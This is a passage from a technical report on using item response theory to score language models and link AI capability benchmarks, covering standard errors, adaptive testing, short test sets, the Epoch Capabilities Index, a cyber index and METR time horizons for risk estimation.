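Across both benchmarks, the average shift would change a model's chance of passing an item by about 22 percentage points. Difficulty was still the most stable item parameter. On a measure of agreement where 1 means the same ranking in every language, difficulty scored 0.54 in mathematics and discrimination only 0.19. Larger models may be more consistent, but these results are a good reason to check item parameters from English before applying them to a test in another language.

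If only a few items behave differently between groups, the analyst can remove them or estimate a separate difficulty for each group on those items. Both fixes are harder when a third or half of the items are affected, because the ability estimates used to match the groups come from the same items. The analyst can repeat the test using only unflagged items to estimate ability, as Paquin and Jain did. Even then, if all the apparently stable items had shifted together, they would appear unchanged and the shift would appear in the other items instead.

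## Scoring a model and stating the uncertainty

Scoring a new language model is much simpler than calibration. The analyst keeps the item parameters fixed at their calibrated values, so the only unknown is the model's ability θ. It is harder to judge how far off the estimate of θ could be.

### From answers to an ability estimate

The likelihood is the same product as in calibration, but restricted to one row of the table and calculated at every possible θ. Multiplying it by a prior, usually the standard normal curve that fixed the scale, and normalizing the result gives the posterior distribution of θ. Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *metabench*, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues both use the peak of the posterior, the most probable ability, as the model's score.

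Under the 2PL with a standard normal prior, the peak lies at the θ that satisfies

sum over items of a(x − P) = θ

Each item contributes the gap between the actual result x and the expected result P, weighted by its discrimination. The θ on the right is the prior's pull towards 0. Software solves the equation by trial and improvement. The width of the curve at its peak gives the standard error:

standard error = 1 / √(1 + sum over items of a²P(1 − P))

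a²P(1 − P) is the item's information, and the 1 is the prior's information. Without a prior, the 1 drops out, leaving the formula that Balkır and colleagues use.

Other estimators exist, though the choice makes little difference on long tests. Li and colleagues use the posterior mean while a test is in progress because it is stable after only a few answers. For their full-length reference scores, they use a weighted likelihood estimator, which replaces the prior with a correction for bias and gives a finite estimate even for a model that passes every item.

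### Two models with the same percent correct

Suppose a test has five items, and two models each solve three of them. The last two columns give the chance of success on each item at the abilities calculated below.

| Item | a | b | Model X | Model Y | P at θ = 0.11 | P at θ = 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | −1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
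| 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

Both models score 60%. The discriminations of the items X solved add up to a weighted total of 0.6 + 0.8 + 1.0 = 2.4. A model at θ = 0.11 has an expected weighted total of 2.29. The difference, 2.40 − 2.29 = 0.11, equals θ, so the equation holds and X's estimate is 0.11. Y's weighted total is 1.0 + 1.5 + 2.0 = 4.5. The expected total at θ = 0.88 is 3.62, and 4.50 − 3.62 = 0.88, so Y's estimate is 0.88.

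The five items provide information of 1.48 at X's estimate and 1.89 at Y's. The standard errors are therefore 1/√2.48 = 0.63 for X and 1/√2.89 = 0.59 for Y. Without the prior, the estimates would be 0.19 and 1.37, each with a standard error of 0.80, so the prior has a large effect on the results of a test this short.

Under the one-parameter model, with the same difficulties and every discrimination set to 1, X and Y both get an estimate of 0.20, with a standard error of 0.70, because only the number of correct answers counts. The gap under the 2PL comes entirely from the discriminations. If the five values of a were in reverse order, so that the easy items had the highest discriminations, X would have the weighted total of 4.5 and the higher estimate, even though Y solved the harder items.

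The 2PL estimates Y's ability to be about 0.8 higher than X's, but the standard error of that difference is 0.87, so there is roughly one chance in five that X is more able.

Y's answers are also unusual. It failed two items that a model at 0.88 would pass 81% and 75% of the time. The probability of its response pattern is about 0.01 at its estimate, compared with 0.13 for X's pattern at X's estimate. The person-fit statistic l_z is −1.9 for Y and 1.1 for X. Five items are too few for a reliable threshold on l_z, but the analyst should read Y's two failed responses before using the score. If they are scoring errors and the analyst blanks those cells, Y's estimate rises to 1.29.

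### Where a test has no items

An item's information is largest when its difficulty equals the model's ability. P is then one half and the information is a²/4. Information falls towards zero as success becomes nearly certain or nearly impossible, because a predictable answer adds little to the ability estimate. The five-item test is most precise near θ = 1, where its steepest item lies.

| Ability | Information from the five items | Standard error from answers alone | Standard error with the prior |
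|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.70 | 1.19 | 0.77 |
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 1.85 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 2.12 | 0.90 |

At θ = 3 the answers provide almost no information, so the standard error with the prior is close to 1, the prior's standard deviation. The printed standard error can be even more misleading than the table suggests, because software computes it at the estimated ability. A model with a true ability of 3 has an 81% chance of solving all five items, and any model that solves all five gets an estimate of 1.38 with a standard error of 0.63. The true ability would then be 2.6 standard errors above the estimate, with no indication of this in the output.

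When a model passes nearly every item, its ability estimate can depend heavily on the prior. This matters for harm estimates because the strongest models are the most likely to score this high. The analyst can check for this by scoring the model again with a wider prior. For a perfect score, raising the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 2 moves the estimate from 1.38 to 2.16 with no change in the answers. An estimate that moves this much is at best a lower bound, and the analyst should report it as one until the model has attempted harder items.

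### What the usual standard error leaves out

The formula treats the item parameters as exact and the benchmark as the only one that matters. It fully accounts for one of the four main sources of uncertainty and partly accounts for another.

| Source of uncertainty | In the usual standard error? | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Few items | Yes | Add up the items' information |
| Uncertain item parameters | No | Rescore the model with many plausible sets of parameters |
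| Repeated runs | In part | Repeat the whole test on other days |
| Choice of benchmarks | No | Score the model on several benchmarks |

Plausible sets of item parameters can come from a bootstrap or from MCMC draws. The total variance is the average squared standard error plus the variance of the estimates across the sets. If Y's estimate had a standard deviation of 0.3 across calibrations, its standard error would rise from 0.59 to 0.66. On a long test, the same calibration uncertainty would raise a standard error of 0.1 to 0.32.

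Selecting the steepest items makes the omission worse, because their discriminations are often overestimated. In a split-half test by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, AdvBench's steepest items kept only 68% of their estimated discrimination. With that loss, a test made of those items would have a standard error about one and a half times as large as the first calibration implies.

The usual standard error accounts for the randomness of a model's answers within a single run, since P(1 − P) is the full variance of a right-or-wrong answer, whatever its cause. Repeated runs need more care because the standard error doesn't account for changes that affect a whole run. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that a company can change the server software or the numerical precision of the weights without changing the model's name, and that hosted models do not reproduce their own responses exactly.

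A second mistake is to treat ten runs of the same 40 items as 400 independent answers, which cuts the calculated standard error by a factor of more than three. If half the variance of an answer comes from how well the item suits the model, ten runs actually reduce the standard error by only about a quarter.

The choice of benchmarks is often the largest source of uncertainty left out of a model's standard error. Suppose a model's abilities on four hacking benchmarks, already on one scale, are 0.9, 1.4, 0.6 and 1.5, each with a standard error of 0.1. The average is 1.1, and combining the four standard errors in the usual way gives it a standard error of 0.05. If the four are treated as a sample of the benchmarks that someone might reasonably have used, the standard error estimated from their spread is about 0.21, though this estimate is rough because there are only four benchmarks.

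Even when ability estimates are precise, models with similar estimates can also answer many items differently. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that a 40-item test can separate 99.5% of 8,911 pairs of models on at least one of their eight safety benchmarks. That is a lenient standard, because each pair has eight chances to differ. The models in the 41 pairs that the test could not separate still differed on a median of 1,052 items.

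### Choosing items for a decision

Suppose a developer has to apply stronger safeguards to any model whose hacking ability exceeds 1.5. Given Y's estimate of 0.88 and standard error of 0.59, the probability that Y exceeds 1.5 is about 15%. Adding test items with high information at 1.5 would help most in moving that probability closer to 0 or 1.

The number of items a developer needs can vary widely with their difficulty. Ignoring the prior, a standard error of 0.2 requires total information of 25. Items with a = 1.5 and b = 1.5 each supply 0.56 at the threshold, so the developer would need 45 of them. Items with the same discrimination but b = −0.5 each supply 0.10, so the developer would need 246.

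*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes two ways to pick a fixed set of items for a general-purpose short test. The first ranks items by their information summed over all the calibration models. This favours the ability level most of those models have, and it can pick many items of similar difficulty. The second adds one item at a time, choosing the one that most reduces the sum of the models' standard errors. Once the most common ability levels have enough items, it picks items for levels that are poorly covered. Neither method gives special weight to a decision threshold, so an analyst who has one should rank items by their information at that threshold.

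People should check such a list for wrong answer keys and make sure it doesn't cover only a few subjects. Li and colleagues recommend explicit content constraints for any reduced test. For a hacking test, that could mean a minimum number of items on each stage of an attack.

A test built for one threshold also measures ability imprecisely far above it. With the 45 items at b = 1.5, a model at θ = 4 would clearly be above the threshold, but its standard error would be 0.66. That is precise enough for the safeguards decision but may be too imprecise for a link function that rises steeply between 3 and 5. An analyst who needs precision for both uses should add a second group of items at the higher level.

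### How adaptive testing works

An adaptive test chooses items as the model takes it. After each answer, the software updates the ability estimate, computes how much information each unused item would supply at that estimate, and gives the model the most informative one. The test ends after a fixed number of items or once the standard error falls below a set value. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which covers medical questions, draws the first item at random, while Li and colleagues begin with the item whose difficulty is closest to 0.

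With the five items above and a starting estimate of 0, item 4 is the most informative, at 0.49. Item 3's difficulty is exactly 0, but it supplies only 0.25 because its curve is flatter. Model Y passes item 4, and its estimate rises to 0.66. Item 5 is now the most informative, at 0.89. Y passes that too, which raises its estimate to 1.20, with a standard error of 0.65.

Two items give nearly the same precision as all five, but the estimate is 0.3 higher than the full test's because the software has not yet offered the easy items that Y fails. Adaptive testing saves money partly by skipping items that a person-fit check relies on. Adding a few easy items to every test is a cheap precaution.

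Percent correct is also nearly meaningless on an adaptive test. The software keeps choosing items near the model's level, and under the 2PL a model passes about half of such items, so strong and weak models end up with similar pass rates. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) warns that the pass rate on these items may not resemble the pass rate on the full benchmark.

*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on shortening benchmarks, describes two practical drawbacks of adaptive testing. The model has to finish one item or batch before the software can choose the next, which takes longer than running everything at once. The delay is minor for multiple-choice questions but serious for hacking tasks that each take an AI agent hours. Different models also take different tests, so reproducing a result requires a complete log of the items.

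Adaptive selection also usually needs a bank of calibrated items. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) notes that such a bank may not exist for a new benchmark, and that safety-critical evaluations may require full coverage anyway. Its alternative keeps the evaluation's content unchanged and uses a statistical rule to decide when the results so far are sufficient.

### Short fixed tests: tinyBenchmarks and metabench

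The first widely used short tests aimed to estimate a model's percent correct on a full benchmark from a few of its items, and they estimated ability as a step in that calculation. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) calibrated items on models from a public leaderboard, grouped items with similar parameters into clusters, and kept one item from each cluster. A new model answers only those items, and one of the paper's formulas combines its results with predictions for the remaining items. For example, if a model passes 62 of 100 items from a benchmark of 1,000, and the fitted curves predict an average of 58% on the other 900, the estimated score is 0.1 × 62 + 0.9 × 58 = 58.4%.

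If the curves are wrong, this prediction will be biased, so the final version averages it with a second score based only on the items the model attempted, with each item weighted by the size of its cluster. The second score gets more weight when the model attempted many items or when the IRT predictions have been inaccurate on other models.

With 100 items per benchmark, the average error was about 2 percentage points. On MMLU, which has about 14,000 items, the error stayed within 4 points for almost every model. The method also worked on the most recent quarter of the leaderboard's models, which the researchers had kept out of the calibration. Maia Polo and colleagues expect larger errors for models that fail easy questions but solve hard ones, as Y does, and for models far more capable than those in the calibration.

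Kipnis and colleagues objected that tinyBenchmarks estimated up to 15 abilities per model from only 395 models. For metabench, they used over 5,000 models and one ability per benchmark. They first cut each of six benchmarks to 350 items by drawing 10,000 random subsets and keeping one that predicted the full score well on other models. They then fitted IRT models and kept the items that supplied information across the whole range of ability, which left 858 of the original 28,632. From these, they predicted the score on a single benchmark with a typical error of 1.24 percentage points, and the average over all six with an error of 0.58. (These are root mean square errors, which give large misses more weight than the average error in tinyBenchmarks.)

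IRT improved predictions more on some benchmarks than on others. At the 350-item stage, predictions that used ability had an error of 0.82 to 0.88 points on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, compared with 1.68 for the best random subset. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the errors were 1.42 and 1.45, respectively.

### ATLAS

ATLAS, the adaptive test that Li and colleagues released in 2025 and presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, measures ability directly. It uses the 3PL. To avoid giving every model the same few items, it picks at random from the five most informative ones at each step. It administers at least 30 items and at most 500, and stops in between when the standard error reaches a threshold. (Fluid Language Model Benchmarking, a similar system from 2025, uses a fixed number of items.)

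The results below are for the strictest threshold, a standard error of 0.1. The ability errors are average distances from the estimate based on the whole item bank, for several hundred models per benchmark that were not used in the calibration. The last two columns show the errors, in percentage points, from using the same answers to predict percent correct.

| Benchmark | Items in bank | Average items used | Ability error | Ability error, 100 random items | Score error | Score error, 100 random items |
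|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 1,045 | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 627 | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| GSM8K | 1,306 | 70 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| ARC | 839 | 89 | 0.084 | 0.183 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

ATLAS measured ability at least as well as 100 random items on all five benchmarks, and it used fewer items. The random items recovered percent correct better on three of the five. Li and colleagues also report much larger ability errors for some of metabench's fixed item sets, but that comparison is somewhat unfair because it uses the ability scale from ATLAS's own calibration, and Kipnis and colleagues built metabench around a different scale.

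The table also provides a rare check on the standard error. If errors follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, their average size is 0.08. The average errors on TruthfulQA and ARC are close to that, but those on the other three benchmarks are nearly twice as large. On HellaSwag, models that hit the 500-item limit without reaching the threshold can't explain the excess. Models there took an average of 41 items and a minimum of 30, so at most about 2% of them could have hit the limit. Some of the excess may come from using different estimators for the short and full tests.

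Overestimated discriminations are another likely cause. A standard error of 0.1 from 41 items requires information of about 2.4 per item, and therefore discriminations above 3. The HellaSwag calibration used 3,467 models, so chance alone should not inflate the discriminations much, but related models that share memorised answers could. An analyst who uses ATLAS's ability estimates in a risk model should probably double the stated standard error on benchmarks like these three, at least until someone finds the cause.

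### How much careful selection gains over random items

Later comparisons are less favourable to careful item selection, at least for recovering percent correct. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on 70 benchmarks, keeping between 2% and 50% of the items. On the 44 text benchmarks, the average error was 3.65 points for tinyBenchmarks, 3.47 for plain random subsets and 2.92 for the paper's own method. That method draws many random subsets and keeps the one on which a few trial models' scores are closest to their scores on a larger pool.

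Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that adaptive selection helped most on very short tests. Ten adaptively selected items estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18 to 34% less error than ten random items. At 25 items the advantage was 4 to 21%, and by 50 items random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. This is unsurprising, since a large enough random sample represents a benchmark better than its most informative items do.

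Occasionally, a random subset of items is unusually easy or hard, which matters more for risk estimates than for rankings. Language models tend to succeed on the same items, so an easy subset raises all their scores together, and Ling and colleagues show that testing more models does not average this error away. The ranking may not change, but a link function based on percent correct would then overstate the harm parameter for every model. An ability estimate from the same items accounts for their difficulty, provided the difficulties were calibrated correctly.

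For a single evaluation that feeds a harm estimate, it is usually worth running every item the budget allows. Cybench has only 40 tasks, so there is little to cut. Short tests are more useful to a developer who checks a model every week during training, or to an outside auditor confirming that a hosted model has not changed. Both can reuse the same small set, but a developer who keeps tuning against it will eventually fit the model to those items. For this reason, Kipnis and colleagues released a second version of metabench that shares no items with the first.

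## Placing different benchmarks and successive models on one scale

An analyst can apply a link function to a new language model only after placing that model on the scale for which experts drew the function. Saturation makes this difficult, because once a model gets a perfect score on a benchmark, measuring a stronger model requires a harder test. ExploitBench, for example, tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. In June 2026, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, by the AI research organisation Epoch AI, still counted it among the unsaturated hacking benchmarks. By September, OpenAI was reporting a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*.

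Developers also change the tests they report. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* relies largely on recent benchmarks or new versions of old ones, such as FrontierCode 2.0 and GDPval v2. Even on a single benchmark, two models' scores may cover different items. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's score on Agents' Last Exam covered all 122 tasks. Claude Fable 5.2's score covered 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks that used a fallback model.

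### Connecting two tests

Linking puts results from different tests on one ability scale. If the analyst has calibrated two tests separately, their scales have different zeros and units, and two numbers, A and B, convert one to the other:

θ on the old scale = A × (θ on the new scale) + B

Difficulties convert the same way, and the analyst divides each discrimination by A. Estimating A and B requires items or models that both tests have in common.

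Suppose a benchmark's owners replace all but five of its items, and that the old and new calibrations have the same unit, so A = 1. The old calibration gives the five items difficulties that are 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 higher than the new one does. The average difference estimates B as 0.7, with a standard error of 0.2. But four of the differences are close to 0.5, and the fifth item may have become relatively easy because newer models memorised it. Without that item, the estimate of B is 0.5, with a standard error of 0.04. Paquin and Jain's comparison of early and recent models on MMLU suggests that such drift is common, so the analyst should set a rule for excluding items before seeing how the exclusions affect the harm estimate.

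Models that have taken both tests are usually easier to find than items that appear in both. A language model can take a new test years after the model's release if someone still has access to it, and unlike a person, it doesn't learn from taking the first test.

| Shared model | Ability on the old scale | Ability on the new scale |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.0 | −1.1 |
| Q | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| R | 2.0 | 0.1 |

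The abilities have a standard deviation of 1.0 on the old scale and 0.6 on the new one, so A = 1.0/0.6 = 1.67. Matching the averages gives B = 1.0 + 1.67 × 0.5 = 1.83. A newer model that has taken only the new test and has an ability of 1.2 on the new scale is at 3.83 on the old scale.

That figure is much less certain than it looks. If each shared model's ability has a standard error of 0.2 in old units on both tests, the join alone adds a standard error of about 0.6 at 3.83, compared with 0.16 for a model near Q. The effect of an error in A grows with distance from the shared models, and the newest models are usually stronger than all of them. Using twelve shared models over the same range would roughly halve the error. Running the new test on stronger models that the old test can still measure would help more.

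Analysts often skip the conversion and calibrate everything together, using one response table with blanks for the tests a model did not take. Models or items shared between tests then put all the results on one scale. But if two separate groups of models took different sets of tests with no items in common, the data contain no information about how the groups compare. Software that uses a prior will still return an ability for every model. If one group dates from 2023 and the other from 2026, a prior centred on 0 would give both groups the same average ability, without any warning.

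### Whole benchmarks in place of items

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, linked 38 benchmarks through the models that had taken several of them. Answers to individual items are unavailable for many benchmarks, so the researchers used average scores and treated each benchmark as if it were one item:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The equation is the 2PL with percent correct in place of a right-or-wrong answer.

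The slope α depends largely on how much the benchmark's items vary in difficulty. If every item has a = 1.5 and the same difficulty, a model needs 1.85 more units of ability to go from 20% to 80% correct. If the difficulties follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 2, it needs about twice as much. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay that uses the same formula, describes the trade-off for benchmark designers. Items of similar difficulty measure a narrow range of capability precisely, while items of varied difficulty cover a wide range but with few items at each level.

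The data contained 1,324 scores for 179 models, which left about four-fifths of the table of models and benchmarks blank. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because those models do little to connect the tests. They chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to minimise the squared prediction errors, with a small penalty on large values. To fix the scale, they set the slope of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 1 and its difficulty to 0. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Although the fit used no release dates, the capability of the best models rose fairly steadily, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67).

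A single capability predicted most scores reasonably well, explaining an average of 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. The errors followed a pattern, with some Claude models doing better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on a benchmark that involves interpreting images. Such errors matter when estimating hacking risk, because general capability would understate the harm parameter of a model that is unusually good at programming. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single capability with four, one of them for agentic tasks.

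Using whole benchmarks has another drawback. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark arbitrarily into two similar halves would double the weight the method gives its questions, even though the answers would be the same. The split would not affect an item-level calibration.

Difficulty estimates are also least certain for the newest benchmarks, because most models score near zero on them and a near-zero score is consistent with a wide range of difficulties. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates these difficulties. If the estimate for a benchmark is 0.3 units too high, a new model judged only by its 50% score on that benchmark will look 0.3 units too capable, which is more than half a year of progress at the estimated rate. The error should shrink as more models reach the middle of the benchmark's range, but analysts often need the estimate before then.

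### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks according to its *Overview*. The formula is unchanged, but Epoch AI now fits it with a Bayesian method instead of least squares, according to its *Methodology*. It now fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In September 2026, Epoch AI listed GPT-6 Astra at 167 on its page for that model.

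The two anchor models' scores have no uncertainty because Epoch AI rescales every draw from the posterior to set them at 130 and 150. The other models' 90% intervals show the uncertainty in their positions relative to the anchors. Other things being equal, a model well above both anchors has a wider interval, because the rescaling magnifies any error in the estimated gap between the anchors.

Epoch AI estimates a separate noise level, σ, for each benchmark. This is the standard deviation of scores around the curve where the expected score μ is 50%. Elsewhere, the standard deviation is

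2σ√(μ(1 − μ))

The noise includes differences in how well a benchmark suits particular models, which the usual standard error of an ability estimate leaves out. An ECI interval can therefore be wide even for a model that has answered thousands of questions.

WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so a model must gain about 35 ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so the same rise takes only 13 points. The next table converts the noise in a single score into ECI points, assuming σ = 0.1, or 10 percentage points, for both benchmarks.

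| Expected score | Uncertainty with slope 0.21 | Uncertainty with slope 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 points | 5.0 points |
| 90% | 3.2 points | 8.3 points |
| 99% | 9.6 points | 25 points |

The drawback of a steep slope is that models reach the top of the benchmark's range sooner. At an ECI of 167, the expected score on ARC-AGI is about 99%, which leaves almost no room to measure further progress. Epoch AI includes a model in the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. This rule is sensible, but it may mean that a very strong model gets no ECI value until harder benchmarks exist.

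An analyst who stores ECI values for a link function should record the date of each one. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says a model's ECI can change even when its own results have not, because every new result enters the same joint fit. Epoch AI may also revise the anchors. The *FAQ* adds that highly specialised models may receive low values despite being very capable in their field, and that developers can raise a model's value by optimising for particular benchmarks.

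### Anthropic's index and the size of a jump

Anthropic maintains its own version, the Anthropic ECI (AECI). Its April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview says the AECI was calibrated on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Only a few models and evaluations connect the internal results to the public ones, so Anthropic warns against comparing AECI values directly with public ECI values. For the same reason, an analyst can't use an AECI value in a link function made for the public index.

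Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its error bar is wide. Anthropic calculated these error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and taking the range that contained 95% of the results. This probably understates how much the choice of benchmarks matters, because samples of that size overlap heavily. For a simple average, the spread across 80% samples is half the standard error that an ordinary bootstrap would give. Anthropic names the selection of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty.

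To test whether its progress had sped up, Anthropic fitted one straight line to its best models up to a chosen breakpoint and another to those after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of the three models before Mythos Preview was the breakpoint. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6. Almost all of the difference between these ratios comes from the later slope, which in the second case depends on just two models released about two months apart. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview a month later, that slope would have been about a third lower for the same gain in capability.

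Simulations by Ho and colleagues are another reason to be careful with slope ratios. When they simulated progress without acceleration, a similar method falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the observation period. In the real data, they found a break in April 2024 with a ratio of 1.95, just below their threshold of 2. Anthropic's ratios range from below that threshold to well above it.

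The system card for Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after Mythos Preview, added a steadier measure: each new model's distance from an extension of the trend line through Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above the line and Mythos Preview about 5.8. At the line's slope of 13.6 points a year, 5.8 points is about five months of progress. This measure avoids dividing by the short time between two releases, though it still depends on Mythos Preview's uncertain position. Opus 4.7 landed near the old trend, so a risk forecast that assumed the steeper slope for every later model would have been wrong.

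### A cyber index with assumed maximum scores

A general ability index is a poor basis for estimating harm that depends on one skill. In a June 2026 analysis, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a single index, the Cyber ECI. On this index, Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

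Some of these benchmarks contain tasks that no model can complete, so Epoch AI assumed a maximum score for each. In ExploitGym, models try to run code of their own choosing by exploiting 898 real vulnerabilities, but its creators estimated that only 60 to 70% of the vulnerabilities allow this. Epoch AI assumed 65% and divided each score by it, so a score of 40% became 62%. About 5% of the descriptions in CyberGym are too vague, so Epoch AI assumed a maximum of 95%.

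The assumption matters much more for scores near the top than for middling ones, where it has little effect. The next table shows how far a model's estimated ability would exceed a benchmark's difficulty, using that benchmark alone and a slope of 1.

| Assumed maximum | Raw score of 50% | Raw score of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.00 | 2.20 |
| 95% | 0.11 | 2.89 |
| 92% | 0.17 | 3.81 |

Lowering the maximum from 95% to 92% raises the stronger model's ability estimate by almost a full unit, although the model has solved no additional tasks. Epoch AI reports that its results were not sensitive to the maximum for ExploitGym as long as it was at least 50%. It was less confident about CyberGym, where it suspected the true maximum was below 95% and the best models had essentially reached it. An analyst can repeat the calculation with several plausible maximums and include the variation in the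 margin of error. Having experts attempt the tasks that every model fails would be better, since it could show which are impossible.

The Cyber ECI mainly measures the ability to exploit known flaws. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for discovering flaws in source code, so a risk model with separate steps for discovery and exploitation should not use this index for both. The label "Mythos Preview" covered both an early checkpoint that was very close to GPT-5.5 and the much stronger version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April. This explains some of the public disagreement about the model. When OpenAI changed how it ran one set of hacking challenges, Epoch AI sensibly kept the results from the old and new set-ups separate.

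Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a later version of the index that adds 34 cyber benchmarks to the general set and fits them jointly. The cyber index can reveal a one-off jump in hacking ability, or a family of models that is unusually good at hacking, but it can't show whether hacking ability grows faster than general ability over the long run. This is because Epoch AI scales each domain's index to match the general one, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet again at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Even if hacking ability had improved twice as much as general ability between those two models, they would still be 20 points apart on the cyber scale.

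### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that evaluates the capabilities of AI systems, gets its difficulties from people instead of estimating them from AI results. Skilled people attempt each task, and the time they need stands in for its difficulty. A language model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. *General capability and capabilities generally*, an essay on measuring AI progress, sets out the formula:

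P = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(log h − log t)))

Here t is the human completion time and h is the model's horizon. This formula closely resembles the 2PL, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty, but METR estimates a slope for each language model rather than for each item.

With α = 1 and natural logarithms, the formula simplifies to P = h / (h + t). A model with a two-hour horizon has an 80% chance on a half-hour task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task.

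Human times make linking much easier. A new task can join the scale as soon as people have completed it, even if no earlier model attempted it, and an expert can picture the unit when estimating a harm parameter. But human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty for an AI system, which may find a tedious task easy and a short, subtle one hard. It also depends on who is timed. According to the essay, METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as its hired testers on tasks from maintaining METR's code. If everybody took twice as long, all the horizons would double but their growth rate would stay the same. The growth rate would also change if the gap between fast and slow workers varied with task length.

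The estimates become unreliable for the strongest models because the suite contains too few long tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite. Suppose the ten longest tasks each take people 16 hours, and α = 1. A model with a 64-hour horizon should pass 8.0 of them on average, and a model with a 128-hour horizon should pass 8.9. Luck changes the count by about one, so the test can barely distinguish the two models. Longer tasks would solve this, but they are expensive because people have to complete them first.

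The time horizon and the capability index agree well where both are available. Ho and colleagues found that capability explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks that had enough data. Their fitted conversion is

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

For GPT-5, with C = 2.65, this gives about three hours. Growth of 0.55 units a year corresponds to a doubling of the horizon roughly every four months. When the index launched, Epoch AI put a doubling at about 5 points on the current ECI scale. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that METR's tasks were not among the index's inputs at that time, so the agreement between the two is evidence that they measure something similar. That evidence covers only the models compared, and using the conversion for much stronger models assumes that the relationship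 stays the same.

### Whether equal steps mean equal gains

Epoch AI says the ECI is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability and capabilities generally* disputes this and argues that no current measure has steps of known size.

The essay's argument starts with the logistic curve, which is the analyst's choice. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, this curve counts a rise from 27% to 50% as one unit of capability and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. Another S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and give different sizes. The essay considers this a fairly minor problem, because the ECI correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models, so any reasonable curve would give similar results.

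A more serious problem is that the method assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape and differs only in position and slope. This assumption makes it possible to distinguish a real acceleration among models from a change in the benchmarks. Without it, the scores establish the order of the models but not the distances between them. Benchmark designers also write new tests to distinguish between the models available at the time. According to the essay, benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones, and many test mathematics, programming or multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models. The essay suggests that this change may account for part of the apparent acceleration in 2024, but describes the evidence as far from conclusive.

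Educational testing has a similar problem. To follow children's progress over several years, test-makers link a series of increasingly difficult tests, a practice called vertical scaling. Depending on the method, the same children can appear to learn faster or slower as they get older. The links can be based on hundreds of items and thousands of test-takers, far more than the roughly 50 benchmarks and 200 models used in the ECI, according to the essay.

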